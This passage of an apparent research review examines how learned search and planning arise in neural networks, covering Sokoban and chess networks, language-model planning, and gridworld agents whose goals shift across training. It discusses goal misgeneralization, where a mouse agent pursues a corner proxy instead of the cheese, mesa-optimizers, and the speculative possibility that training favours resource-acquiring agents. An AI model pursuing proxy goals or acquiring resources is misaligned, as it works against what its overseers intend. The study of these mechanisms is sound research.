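Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it, which prunes the failed part and lets another branch grow. In one level, the network extended a route from the target up a passage and then right into a wall, before abandoning it and finding the correct route. When the researchers forced the values at that wall to be positive, the planned route went through the wall.

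Besides pruning, this network can choose between open routes. The choice matters because the dead-end blocker in the earlier maze example also prunes, and pruning alone would not amount to search. At any one square, each short-term channel strengthens itself and suppresses the channels for other directions, a pattern called winner-takes-all. The researchers built a level in which a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

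To test how much the network depends on its path channels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current position. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The first group is larger, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop. The network therefore relies heavily on routes stored in these channels.

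They also used their account of the mechanism to improve the network. On zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15, the path activations faded before the two ends of the route could meet. Multiplying by 1.2 the weights of the kernels that maintain the state let the network solve such levels up to 25 by 25.

### Does this count as search?

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper on the same network did not find two plans represented at the same time or any mechanism for choosing between them, but the later paper found both.

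The network evaluates routes crudely. The strength of a path channel works somewhat like a score, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it, but it does not measure a route's length. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers showed that length itself does not decide the winner by loading two partial routes into the network's state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The longer one won because it reached the target with a stronger activation.

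Search requires several candidates, at least a rough evaluation and a selection, and the Sokoban network has all three. The 2025 paper also calls the network an agentic mesa-optimizer, which is more debatable. Hubinger and colleagues reserve that term for systems that represent their objective explicitly, whereas this network's preference for short routes exists only in how quickly its kernels extend them. The explanation is also incomplete. For example, it does not cover what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

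### When the winner-takes-all pattern appeared

In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues trace the winner-takes-all connections through the saved checkpoints. They averaged the weights connecting each short-term box channel to itself (self) and to the channels for other directions (cross). In a winner-takes-all circuit, self is positive and cross is negative. They combined the two into one measure:

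(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|).

For the first 10 million steps, both averages were close to zero and the measure was about −1, the reverse of the expected pattern. Between 10 and 19 million steps, self became positive and cross became negative. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, the measure had reached +1. Both connections kept growing afterwards, to strengths of about 0.5 for self and 0.2 for cross.

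The researchers describe the change in the measure as a sharp, rapid phase transition, but the measure would jump even if the weights changed slowly. Whenever self is positive and cross is negative, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the result is exactly +1. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same value as weights of 0.5 and −0.2. With the signs reversed, the result is exactly −1. The measure falls between −1 and +1 only when the two averages have the same sign.

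In the following invented example, both weights change at a constant rate.

| Million steps | Self | Cross | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.008 | 0.005 | −1 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.001 | −1 |
| 14.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 0 | +1 |
| 19 | 0.010 | −0.004 | +1 |

The measure goes from one extreme to the other within a million steps, although the weights don't change abruptly. The result for the real network is therefore good evidence that the connections had the right signs by 19 million steps, but not that the mechanism formed abruptly or was strong enough to work by then. A better test would repeat the removal experiment at successive checkpoints to find the first one where removing the connections leaves both routes active.

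Another limit is that this progress measure, like most, depended on first finding the mechanism in the finished network. The paper states that the extension kernels and the winner-takes-all connections emerged in distinct phases, but its reported measurements date only the winner-takes-all connections. Four more networks trained from different random starts also had path channels and extension kernels, and most of them had the winner-takes-all pattern too. This shows that training tends to produce the same mechanism, but not that it always does so at the same time.

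### How checkpoint spacing can hide the change

With a checkpoint every 20 million steps, a run of 2,000 million steps would have 100 checkpoints after the start, all of them taken after the change of sign was complete. A researcher would have found the finished pattern at 20 million steps and could not have said whether it formed over 19 million steps or one million.

Doubling the interval each time would have worked better with far fewer checkpoints. Saving at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million steps, and so on up to 1,024 million, takes only 11 checkpoints, and the one at 16 million falls within the period of change. But this schedule leaves large gaps late in training, so it would be a poor choice for a mechanism that formed near the end. If researchers don't know when planning will appear, the safest option is to save often throughout the run.

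### Plans and thinking time emerge together

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used much more closely spaced checkpoints in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million moves and examined a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million.

At each checkpoint, they trained two kinds of simple linear probe on the activations at a square. One predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also output "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, so it could do little to work out a route itself. In the finished network, these probes did far better than probes given the board directly.

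The researchers also tested whether extra thinking time helped each checkpoint. They made the player stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels and counted how many more levels the network solved. The pause helped reliably only once the probes could decode the plans well. The plans also began to improve during the pause at a similar point in training. Most of this development happened early, although the probes were still somewhat less accurate at 50 million moves than at the end of training.

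This is the closest anyone has come to watching a planning process and its behavioural effect emerge together. But many things improve early in training, and any two of them will be correlated even if neither causes the other. The probe scores may also have risen because the network's moves became easier to predict. The scores measure how well the activations predict the network's own later moves, which probably become more regular as it learns to play.

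Experiments on the finished network provide the causal evidence. In levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, the researchers edited the activations to mark the short path as one the player would never take and to point the player towards the long one. Editing the third layer made the player take the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size.

They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs to enter later. With a corridor two squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three extra steps to do so. This is expected if the network plans backwards from the far end, because a longer route takes more steps to extend. Repeating the edits and the corridor test at early checkpoints would date the start of planning much better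 than the correlation does.

### The benefit of thinking time can fade

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also measured the benefit of thinking time at different points in training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion steps, some time after the winner-takes-all signs were in place. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly shrank on medium ones.

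The shrinking benefit of extra thinking time does not mean that the network stopped planning. The finished network sometimes gives itself time to think by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each move reduces its reward. Its plans improve faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing it to wait six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early circles. The researchers speculate that the network learned when to pause on medium puzzles, so a forced pause helped less.

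### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional tree search. The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, plays well even without the search, choosing a move after a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) investigates whether the network looks ahead during that pass.

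The researchers used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test the square where the rook will land. They replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right first move.

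Across the puzzles, the square of the player's second move was unusually important. Altering the network's activations at that square in one of the middle layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from this square back to the square of the first move, and a probe that could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the network represents and uses future moves, at least in difficult tactical positions. It is weaker evidence of search, because it concerns only the best line of play.

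*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed this gap with 609 puzzles for studying alternative lines of play. Disturbing the squares used in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests it has more than one candidate available. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy was low at that distance. How the network scores one line against another is less clear than in the Sokoban network.

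A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead, but the late layers favoured safer moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers adjusted a late layer's activations to counter this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost in this way, but failed some that it had previously solved.

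The network learns to imitate the results of the engine's tree search. In these positions, that search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target did not cause the network's errors. The researchers suggest that the network learned a habit of safe play that works in most games and applied it in rare positions where safe play fails.

These three papers analyze finished networks, so they don't show when look-ahead formed. Sandmann and colleagues report that playing strength rises from layer to layer, but this happens within a single pass through the network, not over training. Their result still matters for studying checkpoints, because if an early checkpoint looked ahead and then overrode the answer, a test of its moves alone would date the start of look-ahead too late.

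### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers that do regression are a different candidate for learned optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an argument by von Oswald and others (2023) that transformers perform linear regression on the examples in their input, and in doing so optimize a regression loss inside the network. The basic idea is easy to verify for a single step of gradient descent.

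Suppose that the examples follow a rule y = wx and the network has to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) after one step. The prediction for the new x is then

η[(x₁x)y₁ + (x₂x)y₂ + …].

An attention head without softmax can compute exactly this. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x, multiplies each result by the matching y, and scales the sum by the step size. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new x of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6, which is correct. Further layers could carry out further steps.

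Gradient descent is a form of optimization, but it improves one candidate step by step, whereas search compares several. Taufeeque and colleagues add that it is not agentic behaviour. The argument is about what a transformer computes, so it does not depend on a record of how the computation formed. Hoogland and colleagues followed a small transformer as it learned in-context regression, but the stages they found do not identify its algorithm, so they do not show when gradient descent appeared inside it.

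Theorists have also begun studying how transformers learn to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) calculates the gradients for a transformer that explores a graph by moving to unvisited nodes and returning to earlier ones. The transformer writes each step of the search in its output. An account of internal search would have to explain how the same steps could form within the activations.

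### Planning in language models

Work on language models in 2026 has mostly compared models of different sizes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier text that fits it. For example, a model that plans should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represents "accountant".

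Only the largest of these models chose "an" reliably. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the models in between improved steadily with size. The researchers found features for the planned word. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where a model had chosen correctly, and amplifying them made "an" more likely where it had chosen wrongly. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. But the planning was short-range. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme in advance but did not shape the rest of the line to lead up to it.

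*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for planning in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters and likewise found that representations suited to planning emerge with scale. Neither result is evidence of search, since a model can prepare for one word without comparing it with others. Comparing models of different sizes is also a poor substitute for tracking one model through training. A finished 4-billion-parameter model is not an early version of a 14-billion-parameter one, and the larger model might acquire its planning features in a different order or all at once.

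*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) compares Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). On programming tasks, the model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even on similar problems. Tuning refined planning that the base model already had, so the planning must have begun during pretraining, but we can't tell when from only these two checkpoints.

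A natural next step would be to test for planned words at successive pretraining checkpoints. Qwen 3 has no public intermediate checkpoints, but Pythia does. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, nearly as many as the Qwen 3 model in which Hanna and Ameisen found reliable planning. Pythia is a different model family, so researchers would first have to check whether it plans too.

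## Does an agent's goal change in visible stages?

The Sokoban and chess studies examine how a network plans, but an agent's apparent goal can also change during training. The most detailed record of such a change is in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which researchers at the group Timaeus released in January 2026 and revised in November. The paper uses a gridworld, a simple game on a square grid, and also extends singular learning theory (SLT) to reinforcement learning.

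### From loss to regret

In reinforcement learning, the agent has no correct outputs to copy, so the researchers replace the loss with the regret,

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the average reward of an agent with parameters w, and R_max is the best possible average. If the best agent averages 0.9 and this one averages 0.6, its regret is 0.3.

A reward is not a probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply directly. The researchers define a generalized posterior, in which the weight of w after n episodes is its prior multiplied by e^(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret from those episodes.

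Another agent may have played the episodes, so each episode's weight is the probability of its moves under w divided by their probability under that agent. If an episode has two moves, each with probability 0.8 under w and 0.5 under the other agent, its weight is (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56.

The free energy formula provably still holds with regret in place of loss, so a simple policy with high regret can be more probable than a more complex policy with lower regret until n is large enough.

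The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than an optimal agent would expect from the same starting position. This is true if every move has a fixed effect and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in games of chance, where a bad bet sometimes wins. The January version compared every episode with one average over all starting positions, but even an optimal agent would score below that average from a distant start. The revision uses the best result from the same start and credits Edmund Lau with finding an error in the original assumption.

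The theorem also requires the regret to be an analytic function of the parameters. The network in the experiment uses ReLU neurons, which are not analytic because they have a sharp corner at zero. The network also gives every action a probability above zero, so it can approach an optimal policy but never reach it. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers only an idealized version of this network.

### The mouse and the cheese

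The grid is 13 by 13 squares, including a border of walls. The agent, a mouse, starts on a random open square and can move up, down, left or right. If it reaches the cheese after T moves, it gets a reward of γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ sets how much delay reduces the reward. If time runs out, it gets nothing. With γ = 0.98, the reward is 0.92 for arriving in 5 moves and 0.83 for arriving in 10.

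The mixing parameter α is the share of episodes in which the cheese is placed on a random square. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. The main experiment uses α = 0.6, so the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of episodes. Most of the 25 runs with these settings passed through three phases.

| Phase | Policy | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 |
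| 2 | π2b | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest route | 126.2 |
| 3 | π3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.7 |

At each transition, regret fell quickly and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) jumped, as in the toy model. Randomly placed cheese is on a shortest route to the corner 29% of the time, so a phase 2 agent still reaches the cheese in about 57.5% of all training episodes.

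The LLC estimate does not just restate the regret, because the LLC rose by different amounts per unit of regret at the two transitions. Nor does it simply follow the size of the weights, which grew steadily. The exact values are less reliable than their order. With α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975, the January version reported 30.9, 106.8 and 561.5. Estimating the LLC for one checkpoint took about 5 GPU-hours, compared with 3 for an entire training run.

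### Some runs skip the middle phase

The discount factor affects how much an agent gains by entering phase 2. On the top row, a phase 1 mouse wastes half its moves pushing against the wall. If the cheese is in the corner, five squares away, the mouse needs ten moves on average. With γ = 0.9, it earns an average of 0.41, while a mouse that goes straight there earns 0.66. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 0.91 and 0.96, so the mouse gains much less by entering phase 2.

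The transition times are consistent with this explanation. According to a formula the researchers fitted to their runs, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 at α = 0.6 delays the start of phase 2 from about 740 to about 1,740 gradient steps.

Corner-seeking (phase 2) is a common stage on the way to cheese-seeking (phase 3), but not a necessary one. In a follow-up by the same team, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), 79 of 104 agents trained with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 passed through phase 2, and the other 25 went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. A few runs in the original experiment had a different intermediate phase, in which the agent behaved optimally only if it was on one side of the cheese.

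It is hard to tell from a finished agent whether it used to seek the corner, and the checkpoints are much more informative. At the end of training, agents that had skipped phase 2 differed in their susceptibilities from agents that had gone through it, but mainly because those that skipped it had usually spent longer in phase 3. When Elliott and colleagues compared all the agents 6,000 steps after they entered phase 3, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

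### The network changes while the policy stays the same

Within phases 2 and 3, the LLC estimate gradually fell while the policy hardly changed. In ten runs examined closely, the rank correlation between training step and LLC during phase 3 averaged −0.99. The total curvature of the regret also tended to fall, but less consistently. The researchers attribute this to SGD finding simpler and simpler ways to implement the same policy. That explanation also fits the falling LLC in grokking.

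LLCs for individual layers also change. The last two layers have the highest values in phase 1, when the agent ignores the position of the cheese, but in phase 2 the convolutional layers, which process the image of the grid, have the highest values. This is good evidence that the network has begun to use the image.

The evidence about how the network implements phase 3 is more mixed. At the start of this phase, the susceptibilities formed two clusters, one for starting positions from which corner-seeking already led to the cheese and one for the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggested that the network had kept a simple routine from phase 2 and added a more complex one, and that the two later merged.

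To test for separate routines, the researchers measured how strongly they had to alter the activations to make the agent walk away from the cheese. Some directions were harder to disrupt, but this difference persisted after the clusters had merged and was larger in agents that had skipped phase 2. Similar clusters also formed in most agents trained with α = 1, for which the corner was never special. An inherited corner-seeking routine is therefore not a convincing explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the clusters may be only a temporary effect of a recent transition.

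The LLC may also reveal a change of goal that ordinary tests miss. If the cheese is always in the corner, agents in phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. Using only such episodes, the January version reports mean LLC estimates of 102.5 for phase 2 and 245.7 for phase 3. The standard deviations across runs were 34 and 149, so an estimate from a single run is weak evidence of the agent's phase. The revision moves this analysis to an appendix and says the transition is "frequently visible" in it.

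### An agent can settle on the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner (α = 0), so an agent that sought the corner earned the maximum reward. The agents learned to go to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal, in this case reaching the corner.

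Once such an agent has zero regret, it can't earn more reward by changing. Its regret curve then stays flat, just like that of an agent that has learned to seek the cheese, so there may never be a transition that exposes the wrong goal. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Because both policies have the same regret, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC however large n becomes, and that is probably the corner-seeking policy.

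A few training episodes with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to prevent misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in 1% of levels, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in every level and still come within 0.01 of the best average reward. In their corner mazes, standard training produced misgeneralization unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In another game, with cheese on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent it.

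Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret. For an agent that ignores the cheese, these are levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training on them pushes the agent to change its goal. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. But training must be able to find or create such levels and estimate regret well. In a game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than standard training because its regret estimates were poor.

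Even when the data favour the right goal, training may end before the agent learns it. Elliott and colleagues trained 105 agents with α = 0.6, and nine never reached phase 3. When the researchers removed about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting positions, the share of agents that reached phase 3 fell from 91% to 67%. Removing a mirror-image set near the opposite corner made no significant difference.

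In the positions that mattered, the cheese is next to the corner and the mouse starts along an edge. An agent that goes to the corner ends up one square from the cheese, so an occasional stray move probably earns a reward and teaches it to look beyond the corner. The researchers chose these positions because their susceptibilities stood out during phase 1. They had used an internal measurement to find data that would matter for a later change of goal, though it did not predict when the goal would change.

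### Did the agent have a goal at all?

The researchers defined the phases by behaviour, assigning an agent to a phase if the distance between its action probabilities and those of the ideal policy for that phase was at most 15% of the maximum. The cutoff matters somewhat, since above 16% the method detects phase 2 too early, and below 5% it detects no phases.

The usual definition of goal misgeneralization is also behavioural, so a policy can meet it without containing goal-directed machinery. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes a version by Langosco and others (2022), in which a policy misgeneralizes if it earns little of the intended reward and its actions are better explained as goal-directed than as not goal-directed.

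Nobody has shown that any of the three policies uses search, and all three could work without it. On an open grid, the mouse can follow a shortest route by comparing its row and column with those of the cheese and moving to reduce one of the differences. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's apparent goal can change in stages, but it provides little evidence about how internal search forms.

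### Simpler goals and the amount of training

The researchers argue that this matters for AI alignment because a simpler but worse policy can block the intended one. The simpler policy has the higher posterior probability, and this can last until n reaches the critical sample size. This contrasts with a common view that training gradually refines a policy, so an agent that falls short of the optimum just needs better optimization or more computing power. They suggest that the same trade-off between simplicity and performance could lead reward models to prefer longer answers. It might also favour agents that acquire resources in every environment, if that is simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each one.

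The gridworld results do not fit this explanation well if n is the number of episodes seen in training. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, corner-seeking has a regret of about 0.37. Combining this with the mean LLC estimates for phases 2 and 3 gives a critical sample size of about 4,600 episodes. A single gradient step in the main experiment used 9,600 parallel copies of the game. Yet in the follow-up, only 35% of agents had reached phase 3 after 5,000 steps, or tens of millions of episodes. The calculation ignores constant terms, but these would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

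The way the agent learns offers a simpler explanation for the long plateau. Suppose that moving right earns 1, moving left earns 0, and the agent moves right with probability p. If gradient descent adjusts the score that determines p, then p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Growth is about 60,000 times slower at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5, so an agent that almost never moves right takes a long time to learn to do so. The optimizer in these runs, Adam, would shorten the delay by rescaling small gradients.

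This example also raises a doubt about the LLC estimates. The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the regret, but a phase 2 mouse standing just to the left of the cheese would do better if it sometimes moved right. If the network can change that response without disturbing others, phase 2 is not a local minimum.

The researchers write that their experiments confirm the prediction of phase transitions in the posterior, but the experiments followed SGD and did not sample the posterior at different values of n. Only the unproved Bayesian antecedent hypothesis links SGD's transitions to those in the posterior, and the researchers acknowledge that the relation between them is an open problem.

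The alignment argument is most plausible when the training data do not distinguish the goals, as with α = 0. In that case, a preference for simple solutions is a natural explanation for corner-seeking, and that preference need not come from the posterior. The suggestion about acquiring resources is much more speculative, since the paper does not measure the LLC of any policy that acquires them.

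## Must internal search form through a detectable transition?

Nobody has shown that internal search must form through a detectable transition. The gridworld agents changed their apparent goals in clear stages, but they probably did not search. Researchers have only partial records of how search formed in the networks that do use it. The argument that search has to appear suddenly is fairly strong for a network trained on one all-or-nothing task, but much weaker for a large model that learns many things at once.

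### The argument from complementary parts

The argument has four steps.

1. Search needs a generator that produces candidates, an evaluator that scores them and a selector that acts on the scores.
2. None of these parts lowers the loss without the other two.
3. The gradient on each part therefore stays weak until the others begin to form, after which all three grow quickly together.
4. This rapid growth causes a jump in something researchers can measure.

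The argument that parts useless on their own lead to sudden growth relies on the theory behind S-shaped learning curves. Let g, e and s measure how complete the generator, evaluator and selector are, from 0 to 1, and let the loss be ½(1 − ges)². The gradient on the generator has size (1 − ges)es. If all three parts are 1% complete, this is about 0.0001. If the evaluator and selector are complete but the generator is still at 1%, it is 0.99, nearly 10,000 times as large.

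Search needs these three functions almost by definition, but a network need not learn them separately. In the Sokoban network, for example, the same channels represent the candidate routes and, through the strength of their activations, something like a score for each.

### A test with induction heads

The best experimental test of this reasoning concerns induction heads, which do not search but depend on several parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image. The third image matched one of the first two, and the network had to repeat the matching image's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. For a long time the network guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its loss dropped suddenly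 and its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

All eight attention heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree, and their effects were additive. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven reached about the same accuracy without it. When the researchers trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, each network still went through a plateau and a sudden drop, just somewhat later. The sharp change therefore did not come from adding heads together, although Barez and colleagues attribute it to that combined effect.

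To find the cause, the researchers supplied working parts of the circuit from the first training step and let the network learn the rest, a method they call clamping. The plateau remained when they supplied only the attention to the previous token. When they supplied everything needed to find the matching image, the network learned to copy the label smoothly, with no plateau. When they instead supplied the first layer and the copying, it learned the matching almost as smoothly. They conclude that the jump comes mainly from three interacting subcircuits, which pass on information from the previous token, find the match and copy the label.

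These results are good evidence that interdependent parts can produce a sudden change even if each part would develop smoothly alone. They also show that the argument depends on the parts having to form together, because the plateau disappears when the other parts are already in place.

### Parts that are useful earlier

The claim that the parts of search are useless alone is the weakest step in the argument. A network that plays a game without looking ahead still needs to evaluate positions, and any network that chooses among actions has some kind of selector. If a maze network already scores neighbouring squares and moves to the best one, it lacks only a way to generate longer routes. For this network, e and s in the formula above are both 1, so the generator grows at a rate of 1 − g, which is fastest at the start.

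If search has useful intermediate stages, SGD could reach it in a series of small steps. Abbe and colleagues describe a target that can be learned this way as having low leap complexity. In the experiments in *The staircase property* (2021), networks built complex features from simpler ones they had learned first.

But learning the parts early does not guarantee that the whole will develop gradually. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and with rules about which words belong together, so that a man can walk, for example, but a telephone cannot. The transformers trained mostly on producing valid sentences, and the rest of the time on unscrambling sentences or writing sentences that contained given words.

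The networks learned the grammar within about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, they suddenly went from almost never combining subjects, verbs and objects correctly to always doing so. Their performance on the two narrower tasks jumped shortly afterwards. Grammar and word combinations were already useful for producing sentences, yet the tasks that depended on them still improved abruptly. Similarly, a network could learn an evaluator early for another purpose, and its planning could still improve abruptly once it learned the last missing part.

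The networks were slower to learn which descriptive words fit which nouns. Lubana and colleagues model this as percolation, in which scattered connections join up into one large cluster. Each noun and property is a point, and a line joins a noun to a property when the network has seen them together. Once enough lines exist, most points belong to one cluster, and the network can infer that a noun and a property go together without having seen the pair. For E nouns and K properties, this happens at about √(EK) lines. With 100 nouns and 400 properties, that is 200 lines out of a possible 40,000.

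With the number of nouns fixed, the model predicts that four times as many properties should double the training needed to reach the transition. The experimental results matched this prediction for the descriptive rules. For unscrambling, the same increase in properties multiplied the delay by about eight, and the researchers could not explain why.

In percolation, the large cluster grows continuously from nothing once the threshold is passed, and only its growth rate changes abruptly. In the experiments, the curve for performance on descriptive words bent at this point and then rose steadily with the logarithm of training time. If a search ability formed this way, a researcher looking for a sudden jump in performance might find only a change in slope.

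### A search that deepens gradually

Partial search can also be useful. A network that looks two squares ahead will usually do better than one that looks only one ahead, and one can construct a case in which look-ahead deepens without any jump.

Suppose that a maze network already lists the available routes and estimates the value of each. It chooses among them with probabilities that depend smoothly on these estimates. The true value of a route is v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆, where vᵢ is the contribution of the i-th square along it. The network's estimate is

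w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₆v₆,

and all the weights start at zero. Let the contributions be independent with an average of zero, and let the average of vᵢ² be fᵢ = 1/2^(i−1), so that more distant squares matter less. With the usual factor of one half, the squared-error loss is

L = ½[f₁(1 − w₁)² + f₂(1 − w₂)² + … + f₆(1 − w₆)²].

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate of fᵢ(1 − wᵢ), which gives

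wᵢ(t) = 1 − e^(−fᵢt).

The sum of the weights is a rough measure of how far ahead the network looks.

| Training time | Weight on square 1 | Weight on square 3 | Weight on square 6 | Sum of all six weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 3.2 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 4.1 | 0.03 |
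| 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 5.5 | 0.003 |

At time 1, the network relies mostly on the next square or two. By time 32, it compares routes over six squares. Every weight, their sum and the loss all change fastest at the start and more slowly from then on, so no plateau is followed by a rapid change. The curvature of the loss is the same everywhere. There is also no Bayesian phase transition, because the model is regular and has a single best setting, with a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 3. Dating the start of multi-step search would therefore require choosing a cutoff.

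A careless choice of axis could still make gradual change look like a transition. Each weight follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training time, even though it takes about 22 times as long to reach 90% of its final value as to reach 10%.

The example assumes that the network can already list routes and read off what each square contributes. If those abilities had to form together, they might have produced a jump earlier in training. The example therefore proves only that a network can go from shallow to deep search without a transition. It does not explain how the network would first learn to compare routes.

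### How transformers learn graph search

Experiments on graphs provide some evidence about that earlier stage. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to find paths. Given a list of one-way links between points, a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. Simple random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and networks trained on them did badly when they had to look further. The researchers therefore built training graphs on which shortcuts would fail and all look-ahead distances were equally common. Networks trained on these graphs learned the task almost perfectly.

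In the successful networks, the activations for each point recorded the set of other points reachable from it. Successive layers merged these sets, so the sets could double in size from one layer to the next. The network could then pick a neighbour from which the goal was reachable. This fits the definition of search reasonably well, with the neighbours as candidates and reachability as the evaluation.

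The loss first settled near 1, at what the paper describes as a local minimum, and fell close to zero only later, if at all. Larger networks reached this plateau sooner but did not reliably leave it sooner. With larger graphs, the share of runs that had succeeded after 236 million examples shrank towards zero.

The argument from complementary parts predicts this pattern of a long plateau followed by a drop. However, the training graphs were designed to make heuristics useless, which also removed the most obvious gradual route to search. The researchers analyzed trained networks and, for comparison, an untrained one, so they do not show whether the merging developed suddenly or grew slowly during the plateau, as the circuit does in grokking.

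When training data is less carefully chosen, a model can learn a mixture of an algorithm and a heuristic. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports this for transformers trained on random graphs to judge whether two points are connected. A transformer with L layers could reach at most 3^L steps, or 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The algorithm's share of such a mixture could grow gradually.

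Smooth learning is also possible in theory. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that, as training time t increases, the weights behind forward moves grow like 2 log t and those behind backtracking like log t. The loss on unseen graphs eventually falls at least as fast as a power of t, which for graphs of 16 points is t^(−15/16). But the proof fixes the first layer in advance, along with the matrices that determine what the second layer's heads pass on. As in the clamping experiments, most of the mechanism is already in place, so smooth learning would be expected.

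The simulations in that paper also show how test performance can jump while the mechanism changes gradually. From about time 40, the network chose a valid move in every kind of test situation except one, in which the current point also had a link back to the point the search had just come from. The network did not handle all of these cases correctly until about time 20,000, although the weights behind its choices had been growing smoothly. A benchmark made up of the hardest cases could therefore show sudden success without a structural transition in the network.

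### Is search a separate solution?

A second argument for a transition is based on complexity. If heuristics and search are distinct solutions with different LLCs, a network's LLC should change when it moves from one to the other, even if its loss stays constant.

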